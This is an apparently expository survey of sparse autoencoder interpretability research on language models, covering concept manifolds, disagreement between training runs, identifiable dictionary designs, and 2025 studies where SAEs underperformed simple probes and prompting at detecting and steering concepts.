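Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this scattering systematically. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface along which a concept such as temperature or colour varies. The researchers distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold. In shattering, each latent covers a separate piece of the manifold. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and are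 partly redundant.

The first experiment used synthetic data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, with four shapes mixed into each input. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to compact capture when k was about 4. As k grew, they used more redundant latents. This training setting therefore affected the outcome, but even the best setting was limited, because most of the shapes need two or more directions each and four active latents cannot fully span four such shapes at once.

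For the main test, the experimenters trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The SAEs had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and most had an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. The experimenters produced each manifold by varying one item in a fixed sentence, such as the number in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They then chose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variation, and measured how well the chosen latents reconstructed the manifold.

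Averaged over manifolds and kinds of SAE, reconstruction kept improving long after the group had as many latents as the manifold has dimensions, an effect called dilution. On the manifold of years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which fired on one year in ten, and others for the decade. Each latent can be given a sensible label, but none of the labels shows that the model places the years along a continuous curve.

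The evidence is limited because sentences that differ only in a temperature will tend to give activations that vary smoothly with it, whether or not the model treats temperature as a single object in ordinary text. All the language-model tests also used one layer of one model. Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture is possible under certain conditions, but Shi and colleagues observe that the proof assumes a small spanning group of latents, which did not appear in the measurements on Llama.

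### What another loss could achieve

The Matryoshka SAEs in this test used the loss that had removed most absorption, and a loss could in principle discourage dilution as well. For example, it could reward latents for firing together in small, fixed groups. But every latent in a standard SAE adds a non-negative multiple of one direction, so reaching every point of a circle centred on zero takes at least three latents, whatever the loss. At best, each manifold would have its own small, fixed group of latents, and researchers would still have to find each group and interpret it as a whole.

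Finding groups of related latents in existing SAEs is possible but unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tried to sort them back into their groups. Comparing decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done to find circles, failed, but statistics on which latents fire together worked. The best of these statistics separates direct links between two latents from links that arise only because both depend on a third. Its assumptions do not strictly hold for TopK SAEs, where a fixed number of latents must fire. The same approach also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

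*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the company where much of this work took place, describes the grouping as a clear success. It also says that processing SAE directions afterwards is probably not the most efficient way, and that new architectures are in development.

### Dictionaries of planes and quadratic forms

One change of model class is a block-sparse dictionary, which divides the decoder directions into small blocks and selects whole blocks. Within an active block, the coefficients can take any values, positive or negative. A suitable penalty charges each block for the length of its list of coefficients:

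λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …)

where z₁ is the list for the first block, and so on. On the circle of days, a block of two perpendicular directions has the coefficients (cos θ, sin θ), whose length is 1 at every angle. The penalty is then no higher than for seven separate latents, so the incentive to scatter the days disappears. If points between the days also occur, the block is better, because it reconstructs them exactly. The drawback is that someone has to choose the block sizes, and a block of two can just as easily hold two unrelated features that often occur together.

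Bilinear autoencoders replace the latents themselves. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents whose value is a weighted sum of squared projections:

z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

When a latent has two perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, both with weight 1, its value at any point on the circle is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is always 1. The latent therefore responds equally to every day of the week, though the day can be identified by projecting the activation onto v₁ and v₂. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in x instead of x itself, so it cannot distinguish x from −x.

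Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Latents limited to one squared projection reconstructed worst, latents that combined a few did better, and unrestricted latents did best. But the unrestricted latents used so many dimensions that they were hard to interpret. In the middle version, about five dimensions captured most latents well, and individual examples showed clusters and curves that a single direction would miss.

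The new model class does not settle which units are the right ones. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed only 15 to 50 percent between autoencoders, although the overall subspaces agreed more than 90 percent at similar levels of sparsity. They have not yet tested how removing or changing these latents affects the language model, so the evidence concerns the shape of the activations and not how the model uses it.

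### Circles made of ordinary features

A circle in the activations might also be a by-product of compression. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Each of 10,000 words was a separate feature, either present or absent, and the autoencoder had to compress them into 1,000 dimensions. The twelve months were twelve of these features, yet their learned directions formed a circle in calendar order.

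The circle comes from the text, where neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, giving the correlations between months a circular pattern. An autoencoder with too few dimensions can use this pattern by giving correlated words similar directions, so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". In a simpler experiment with twelve features, the circle appeared when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

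If months in a language model work this way, an SAE with one latent per month already has the right features, and replacing it with a dictionary of planes would be a mistake. The copying experiments on calendar arithmetic cannot rule this out, because the plane of the circle would carry the information about the month either way. Bhalla and colleagues also found that predictions change smoothly when they move an activation from one day towards the next, but mixing two ordinary features would have much the same effect.

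Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's circle of days reflects a continuous notion of time. This is harder to explain with seven on-off features, though times of day could be correlated features in their own right. Prieto and colleagues themselves distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value, and use the distinction to explain structured representations that arise without correlations. Temperatures and ages look more like values than days and months do, so they are better candidates for structure that no single SAE latent can represent.

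## Why two training runs give different dictionaries

A plane containing a circle has no natural pair of axes, so many groups of latents can describe it equally well. The group an SAE learns may depend on its seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights. This seed instability extends well beyond circles. It matters because a dictionary can hardly be the list of features a model uses if a second run on the same activations would give a different one.

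### How much two runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

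Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so chance almost never produces a value of 0.7. Two directions that meet the 0.7 threshold can still be meaningfully different, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs slowly raised the share of latents with a counterpart in another SAE, but with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

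Latents found in both runs had better interpretability scores on average, but some unmatched latents were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet had a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other run. A single run therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

### Thirty percent or 94 percent

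Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, had reported far better agreement. In their comparison of SAEs of the same width, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Leask and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 small |
| Widths trained | about 131,000 | 768 to 98,304 |
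| Activation function | TopK | ReLU with an L1 penalty |
| Matching rule | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | nearest decoder direction |
| Latents shared | 30% | 94% |

Paulo and Belrose varied most of these factors separately. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. On Pythia, agreement fell as they widened the dictionary or raised k, and rose with longer training. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, instead of pairing latents one-to-one, made almost no difference to the measured agreement.

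Their requirement that encoder directions also match could matter more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of latents had a close decoder match in another run, but under 2 percent matched in the encoder as well. So part of the gap between 30 and 94 percent may come from how a match is defined, but the activation function and the width account for some of it under any definition.

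Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause. Absorption is worse at low L0 and after longer training, but they found that runs agreed less at high k and after shorter training. They attribute the instability to the loss's many local optima, and suggest that TopK's abrupt selection of latents makes this worse.

### Stitching, meta-SAEs and canonical units

Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical. Agreement between seeds bears only on uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths.

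Stitching tests a narrow SAE's completeness by inserting latents from a wider SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the inserted latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If it rises, the narrow SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the wide SAE, 657 latents had a decoder similarity of at most 0.7 with every latent in the narrow one. One of the 657 responds to "make sure". When inserted into the narrow SAE individually, 628 of them reduced the error, and inserting all 657 together cut it by almost 10 percent. Of the 879 latents above the threshold, 598 increased the error. The threshold therefore correctly predicted whether a latent would reduce or increase the error for about 80 percent of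 latents, which makes it a useful but imperfect rule of thumb.

The latents above the threshold can replace their counterparts in the narrow SAE, which usually lowers L0. Some of these replacements each resemble several narrow latents. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. If there are instead nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active at a time. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations once the dictionary has room for them, even if colour and shape are independent.

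They trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE, to test whether real latents are combinations of this kind. It had 2,304 meta-latents and represented each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents with about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a narrow SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

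Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of atomic features, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task. Their evidence is strong on completeness but weaker on atomicity, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. A meta-SAE would also find structure if "Einstein" were a single feature whose direction lay close to those of related features, as Prieto and colleagues found for correlated words. The decomposition therefore shows how the directions are related, but not whether the model builds "Einstein" out of the parts.

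### One dominant direction, divided differently each time

In some models, much of the disagreement between runs about the latents that seem most important has a single cause. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models they studied, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no counterpart.

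Two training runs give different dictionaries because massive activations create a dominant direction that latents can reconstruct in many ways. Let v be a unit vector in that direction and u any unit vector perpendicular to it. A single latent pointing along v can reconstruct v with an activation of 1. Two latents pointing along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2 can also reconstruct v, with activations of 1/√2 each, because their u components cancel. There are infinitely many such pairs, since u can be any perpendicular direction, and different runs may learn different pairs.

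The same example explains why these latents look important. If a researcher sets the first latent to zero, the output is (v − u)/2, which contains a component along u that was absent from the activation. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a top-ranked latent outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage in four models. The top-ranked latents were mostly ones whose removal breaks a cancellation.

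TopK doesn't penalize the size of activations, so training doesn't favor the single latent over the pair when k leaves room for both. An L1 penalty does favor it, because the single latent's activation is 1 while the pair's add up to 1.41. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The penalty that causes shrinkage can thus also make dictionaries more reproducible. Reconstruction did not get worse in this experiment, so any shrinkage must have been slight.

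The main remedy, removing the dominant direction before training, raised agreement between runs on the top 50 latents from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. Keeping the original training but excluding from the ranking any latents that point even slightly along the dominant direction worked about as well, giving 77.5–96 percent agreement. A better ranking method can therefore replace retraining for finding reproducible important latents, but only retraining improves the reconstructions.

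Neither remedy makes the rest of the dictionary much more consistent between runs. The latents that divide up the dominant direction are only about 1 percent of live latents, and agreement across whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

### Designs that aim for a unique answer

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and latent activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

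The second requirement does not follow from the first. Suppose that every run learns the same four directions, (v + u)/√2, (v − u)/√2, (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, where w is perpendicular to both u and v. The input v then has two perfect descriptions that share no latent, and different encoders may choose different ones. To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues use a condition from the theory of sparse coding:

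(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If two different codes gave the same reconstruction, their difference would be nonzero but reconstruct to zero, which the condition forbids for any δ below 1. Checking every possible combination of latents is infeasible, so they impose the condition only on combinations that occur in the data. They prove that SAEs that satisfy it are nearly identifiable if the reconstruction error is small and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

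They made three changes to a TopK SAE. The activation function now keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. An extra loss term pushes the dictionary towards the condition above. The encoder now refines its output over five steps. Only the extra loss term is a change to training alone.

In the table, dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity of matched latents. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, and those on Pythia-160M had 40 active at a time.

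| Design | Similarity, synthetic data | Overlap, synthetic data | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed, extra loss term | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Signed, extra loss term, five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full design is almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data. On Pythia it reconstructs activations best but is less reproducible than the ordinary TopK SAE. The synthetic data also favoured signed activations, because Nelson and colleagues generated it with positive and negative strengths.

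On Pythia, the extra loss term made the SAE's own choice of latents less consistent but made the choices of a slower search over the same dictionary more consistent. It made both more consistent in the vision model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues infer from the low reconstruction error that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the encoder's expressive power. Real activations may also lack a unique sparse description, for instance where they contain curved structure. In that case, better optimisation would not be enough.

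Jedryszek and Crook tried a much simpler change to training, a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But about 90 percent of the latents collapsed. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents would learn much the same features, but they did not test this. Aligned training, described earlier, also raised agreement without such a collapse.

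### Agreement built into the comparison

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) introduced Mutual Feature Regularization in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. The method trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents. On synthetic data, latents that several SAEs had learned were more likely to correspond to true features, and the method helped SAEs find those features. It also improved reconstruction by up to 21 percent on GPT-2 small and 7 percent on recordings of brain activity.

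Those percentages measure reconstruction, not agreement between SAEs, which would be hard to interpret here. When two SAEs learn the same latent independently, that is some evidence that the latent reflects the data, but the match is much weaker evidence if the loss encouraged it. A fair test would compare SAEs from separate groups trained independently of each other.

Two training runs can produce similar dictionaries simply because they started from the same decoder. This matters for archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary to combinations of actual data points. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports stability scores of only about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, and much higher scores for the new method with no loss in reconstruction quality. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this advantage to the runs' shared initial decoder and to the way the score works.

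The score is also higher for latents that stay close to the average activation. Suppose the average has length 10, and two latents each equal the average plus a vector of length 1, where these two vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the average. The latents' cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, but subtracting the average first would reduce it to 0. *Ablating Archetypes* leaves open whether the restriction has other benefits.

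Shared seeds are easy to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this.

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Much of the remaining disagreement between runs may come from dividing the same region of activation space differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and widths. It found that unstable latents, though not individually reproducible, were concentrated in subspaces that recurred from run to run.

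Suppose activations are spread evenly in all directions in a plane. One run might learn three latents pointing 120 degrees apart, which together can represent every point in the plane. A second run might learn the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees. Both have the same loss, but each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart in the other run, so the usual test finds no shared latents even though both runs found the same plane. If the data were this symmetrical, a loss could select one arrangement only by an arbitrary convention. Treating the whole plane as one unit would avoid the choice, but that would change the model class.

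Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. This seems consistent with Delisle and Tan's results, which show a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility over whole dictionaries in all their models. The relationship reversed only among the very highest-ranked latents, which were the least reproducible.

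Gerasimov and colleagues pooled distinct latents from SAEs trained with several seeds, which produced more stable SAEs with the same explained variance. This requires several training runs, but the finished SAE needs no new kind of encoder.

### Unstable sets of latents

Researchers often interpret the whole set of latents active on an input, and two runs can agree fairly well on the dictionary but not on these sets. In the TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia, matched latents had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.398. This means that about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run had their counterparts active in the other.

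Bolik and colleagues studied a different instability, which occurs within a single SAE when adding "yellow" before "shovel" switches off many of the latents for "shovel". On synthetic data built from known directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept each feature's latents active when two features appeared together. The failure in language models is therefore not inherent in the SAE's equations, except that a TopK SAE already using all k places must drop a latent whenever it adds one. Perfect agreement between seeds would not fix this instability, because every run could lose the same latents.

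### More data

Longer training improved agreement in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the amount of data more closely. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference at the smaller budgets, but the dictionaries were still changing. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed the strict matching test rose throughout:

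| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The diminishing returns in the title thus apply to reconstruction and several other benchmark scores, but not to reproducibility. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction error levelled off would get a much less reproducible dictionary than they could have got with more data.

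However, these figures do not measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2,782, in one case). That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as both amounts grow, but only if the loss has a single best dictionary and training finds it. More data removes differences due to sampling, but it doesn't determine which dictionary training finds when several have the same loss on unlimited data.

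### Is agreement the right goal?

Nelson and colleagues consider identifiability a "bare minimum" for finding a model's true mechanism, since two conflicting accounts cannot both be correct. But different dictionaries need not conflict. The two arrangements of latents in a plane describe the same thing. Two runs might also each find a different subset of the true features. If a model had 100,000 equally useful features and each SAE had room for 30,000, two flawless runs would share only about 30 percent of their latents. In its simple form, this explanation predicts that wider SAEs agree more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. It could still apply to the rare features that wide dictionaries add.

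High agreement between runs can also be misleading. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, normally gives the same directions on every run, but they need not correspond to concepts. In Delisle and Tan's experiment with the L1 penalty, 73 percent of the top 50 latents still pointed partly along the dominant direction, and the number of such latents in the whole dictionary had grown from 65 to 1,307. The runs still divided that direction among many latents, although they did so much more consistently.

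Agreement between runs is most useful as a check on individual latents. If a latent appears in only one of nine runs, a researcher needs other evidence before treating it as part of the model. A latent that appears in all nine is less likely to be an accident of the starting point, but it may still be wrong in a way that lowers the loss. For example, absorption lowers the standard loss, so runs that optimise that loss well could all learn a "starts with S" latent that misses "short", and comparing more seeds would not reveal the gap.

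## The 2025 failures on practical tasks and the dispute over their cause

Absorption rates and agreement between runs measure a dictionary's quality only indirectly, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against. In early 2025, three research groups published more direct tests, comparing SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that are useful in themselves, such as detecting harmful requests. The simpler methods did better in all three studies, and researchers still disagree about why.

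### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting a concept in a text and of steering, which means making a model's output involve a chosen concept. It used two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept was a label that an automated system had given to a latent in Gemma Scope, so it came with a latent that supposedly represented it.

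They also used language models to generate 144 labelled training examples per concept. The simplest supervised method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. The resulting direction is used both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it.

AUROC, the detection measure, is the probability that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights.

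| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means beat SAEs on both tasks, and prompting was far better than either at steering. A linear probe steered worse than the SAE latents.

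Much of the failure at detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, they closed about 90 percent of the gap to difference in means. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a good detector, but the label was on a different latent. Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

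### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAEs might improve a classifier. They reasoned that when training data are scarce or unreliable, a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

The study tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other classifiers trained on the raw activations.

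To avoid choosing methods with hindsight, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks the best method for each task on validation data. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new examples. With up to 1,024 training examples, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without the SAE option. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 percent of the data. When training data was mislabelled, the validation labels were unreliable too, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

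Logistic regression also performed better when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Absorption could leave such a gap in a latent for the phrase in any language, but the model might instead represent the English phrase separately, in which case the latent would match the model's representation.

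Some early results had favoured SAEs. On 19.6 percent of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat a baseline restricted to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 percent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say this pattern recurred throughout the project.

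They also compared eight kinds of SAE, from the 2023 ReLU design to the Matryoshka SAE, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer kinds gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The changes that had improved reconstruction and reduced absorption brought no clear benefit on these tasks.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a study of one safety task, detecting whether a user intends harm. They added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking texts innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

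A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this shifted test. Probes using a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but were distinctly worse on the shifted test. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with few inputs is less able to learn misleading patterns.

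Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had learned from the wrong data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on real conversations. The team therefore trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and separately fine-tuned the existing ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

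The team could not close the rest of the gap. They tried resetting some latents to free them to learn new features, starting the fine-tuning from different points, and adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data. None of these changes made a significant difference, although the experiment may have been too noisy to reveal small effects.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction instead of on a few latents. On test data that differed from the training data, this probe scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activations. With an SAE fine-tuned on chat data, it scored 0.039 lower, so fine-tuning closed only about a fifth of the gap. On examples similar to the training data, the probe scored at most 0.0024 lower. The reconstruction therefore lacked information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases.

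The same post describes a change to the loss that removed most of the latents that fire on more than about 10 percent of tokens, which was the problem it was meant to fix. The usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average firing rate across latents, so two latents that each fire on 10 percent of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 20 percent and one that never fires. Smith and colleagues added a term based on squared firing rates, which is twice as large for the second pair. Reconstruction became modestly worse, and the team was unsure whether the resulting SAEs were better overall.

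The team gave lower priority to research on improving SAEs because of the study, other negative results at the time, and known defects in SAEs. They said the field was probably over-invested in SAEs, but did not call SAEs useless. They singled out the Matryoshka loss as an encouraging sign.

### Was the dictionary at fault, or the test?

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for their result. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, and better training could help with both. Setting L0 at the wrong level could cause an SAE to learn concepts badly. The SAEs might also have represented misleading patterns as cleanly as real signs of harm, in which case a person could remove the misleading latents by hand.

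Their remaining explanation was that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would not help. Suppose a score for harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent features that all vary equally. A probe limited to 20 perfect latents would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with that score, while a linear probe on the activations can use all 100 features. The team thought this might indicate a fundamental problem, since people want to detect concepts such as harmful intent. They guessed that several of these causes contributed.

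Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating the result as evidence about SAEs. He thought that even a complete and perfectly understandable decomposition might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. The experiments tested a general claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He argued that a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use.

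One of the DeepMind authors replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but thought a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also stressed that he had changed his mind because of many failures, and that the few successes seemed niche or contrived.

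Marks's objection is persuasive for the probes that used a few latents, but it does not apply to the probe on the full reconstruction, which had no limit on the number of latents and still did worse on unfamiliar examples. This is evidence of a real fault in the SAEs, though a smaller one than the failure of single latents suggests.

Although the two sides disagreed over the test, they shared some views about SAEs. A DeepMind author described SAEs as closer to clustering than to a method for finding a model's true directions, and Marks said he had always treated them as "fancy clustering". Marks also thought that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had reason to change their minds.

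Marks saw most of the value of interpretability in cases where nobody has data that isolates the problem. He and his colleagues had worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words, a simpler method, later worked well too. Marks accepted that this made the success less impressive, but he did not accept that it refuted the general argument. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often lack such data, since they could put the same effort into creating it.

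### Choosing better latents for steering

Later work on steering most supported the view that researchers had used the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pointed out that a latent can detect a concept without causing the model to produce it. When they strongly amplified a latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 that responded to the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". When they amplified a latent in a later layer that promoted the word "hair", the model produced coherent sentences about hair.

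To find latents of the second type, they work out which tokens a latent's decoder direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's output layer. They then amplify the latent once on a neutral prompt and check whether those tokens become likely. This "output score" takes one pass through the model and needs no labelled data.

On AxBench's two layers of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave the following steering scores:

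| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues had reported. But selection raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31 when compared with Arad and colleagues' own repeat of the experiment. Discarding latents also discards their concepts, so the SAE average covers fewer concepts than the averages for LoRA and prompting.

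In the most direct reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automated labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched a latent with a tag such as "baseball" if the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted well whether a post had that tag. Among the pairs that met a minimum output score, they kept the 50 best from each site.

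With these labels, steering on several of the sites matched the LoRA score from AxBench. In one example, a model with an amplified "alcohol" latent correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The output score contributed little, so most of the gain came from better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with high and low L0 steered about equally well.

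The comparison with LoRA is biased towards the SAEs, however. The LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, while the SAE score comes from new ones that were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from latents that had a good label, whereas a user normally starts from a concept and may find no latent for it. Prompting remained better overall, and the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

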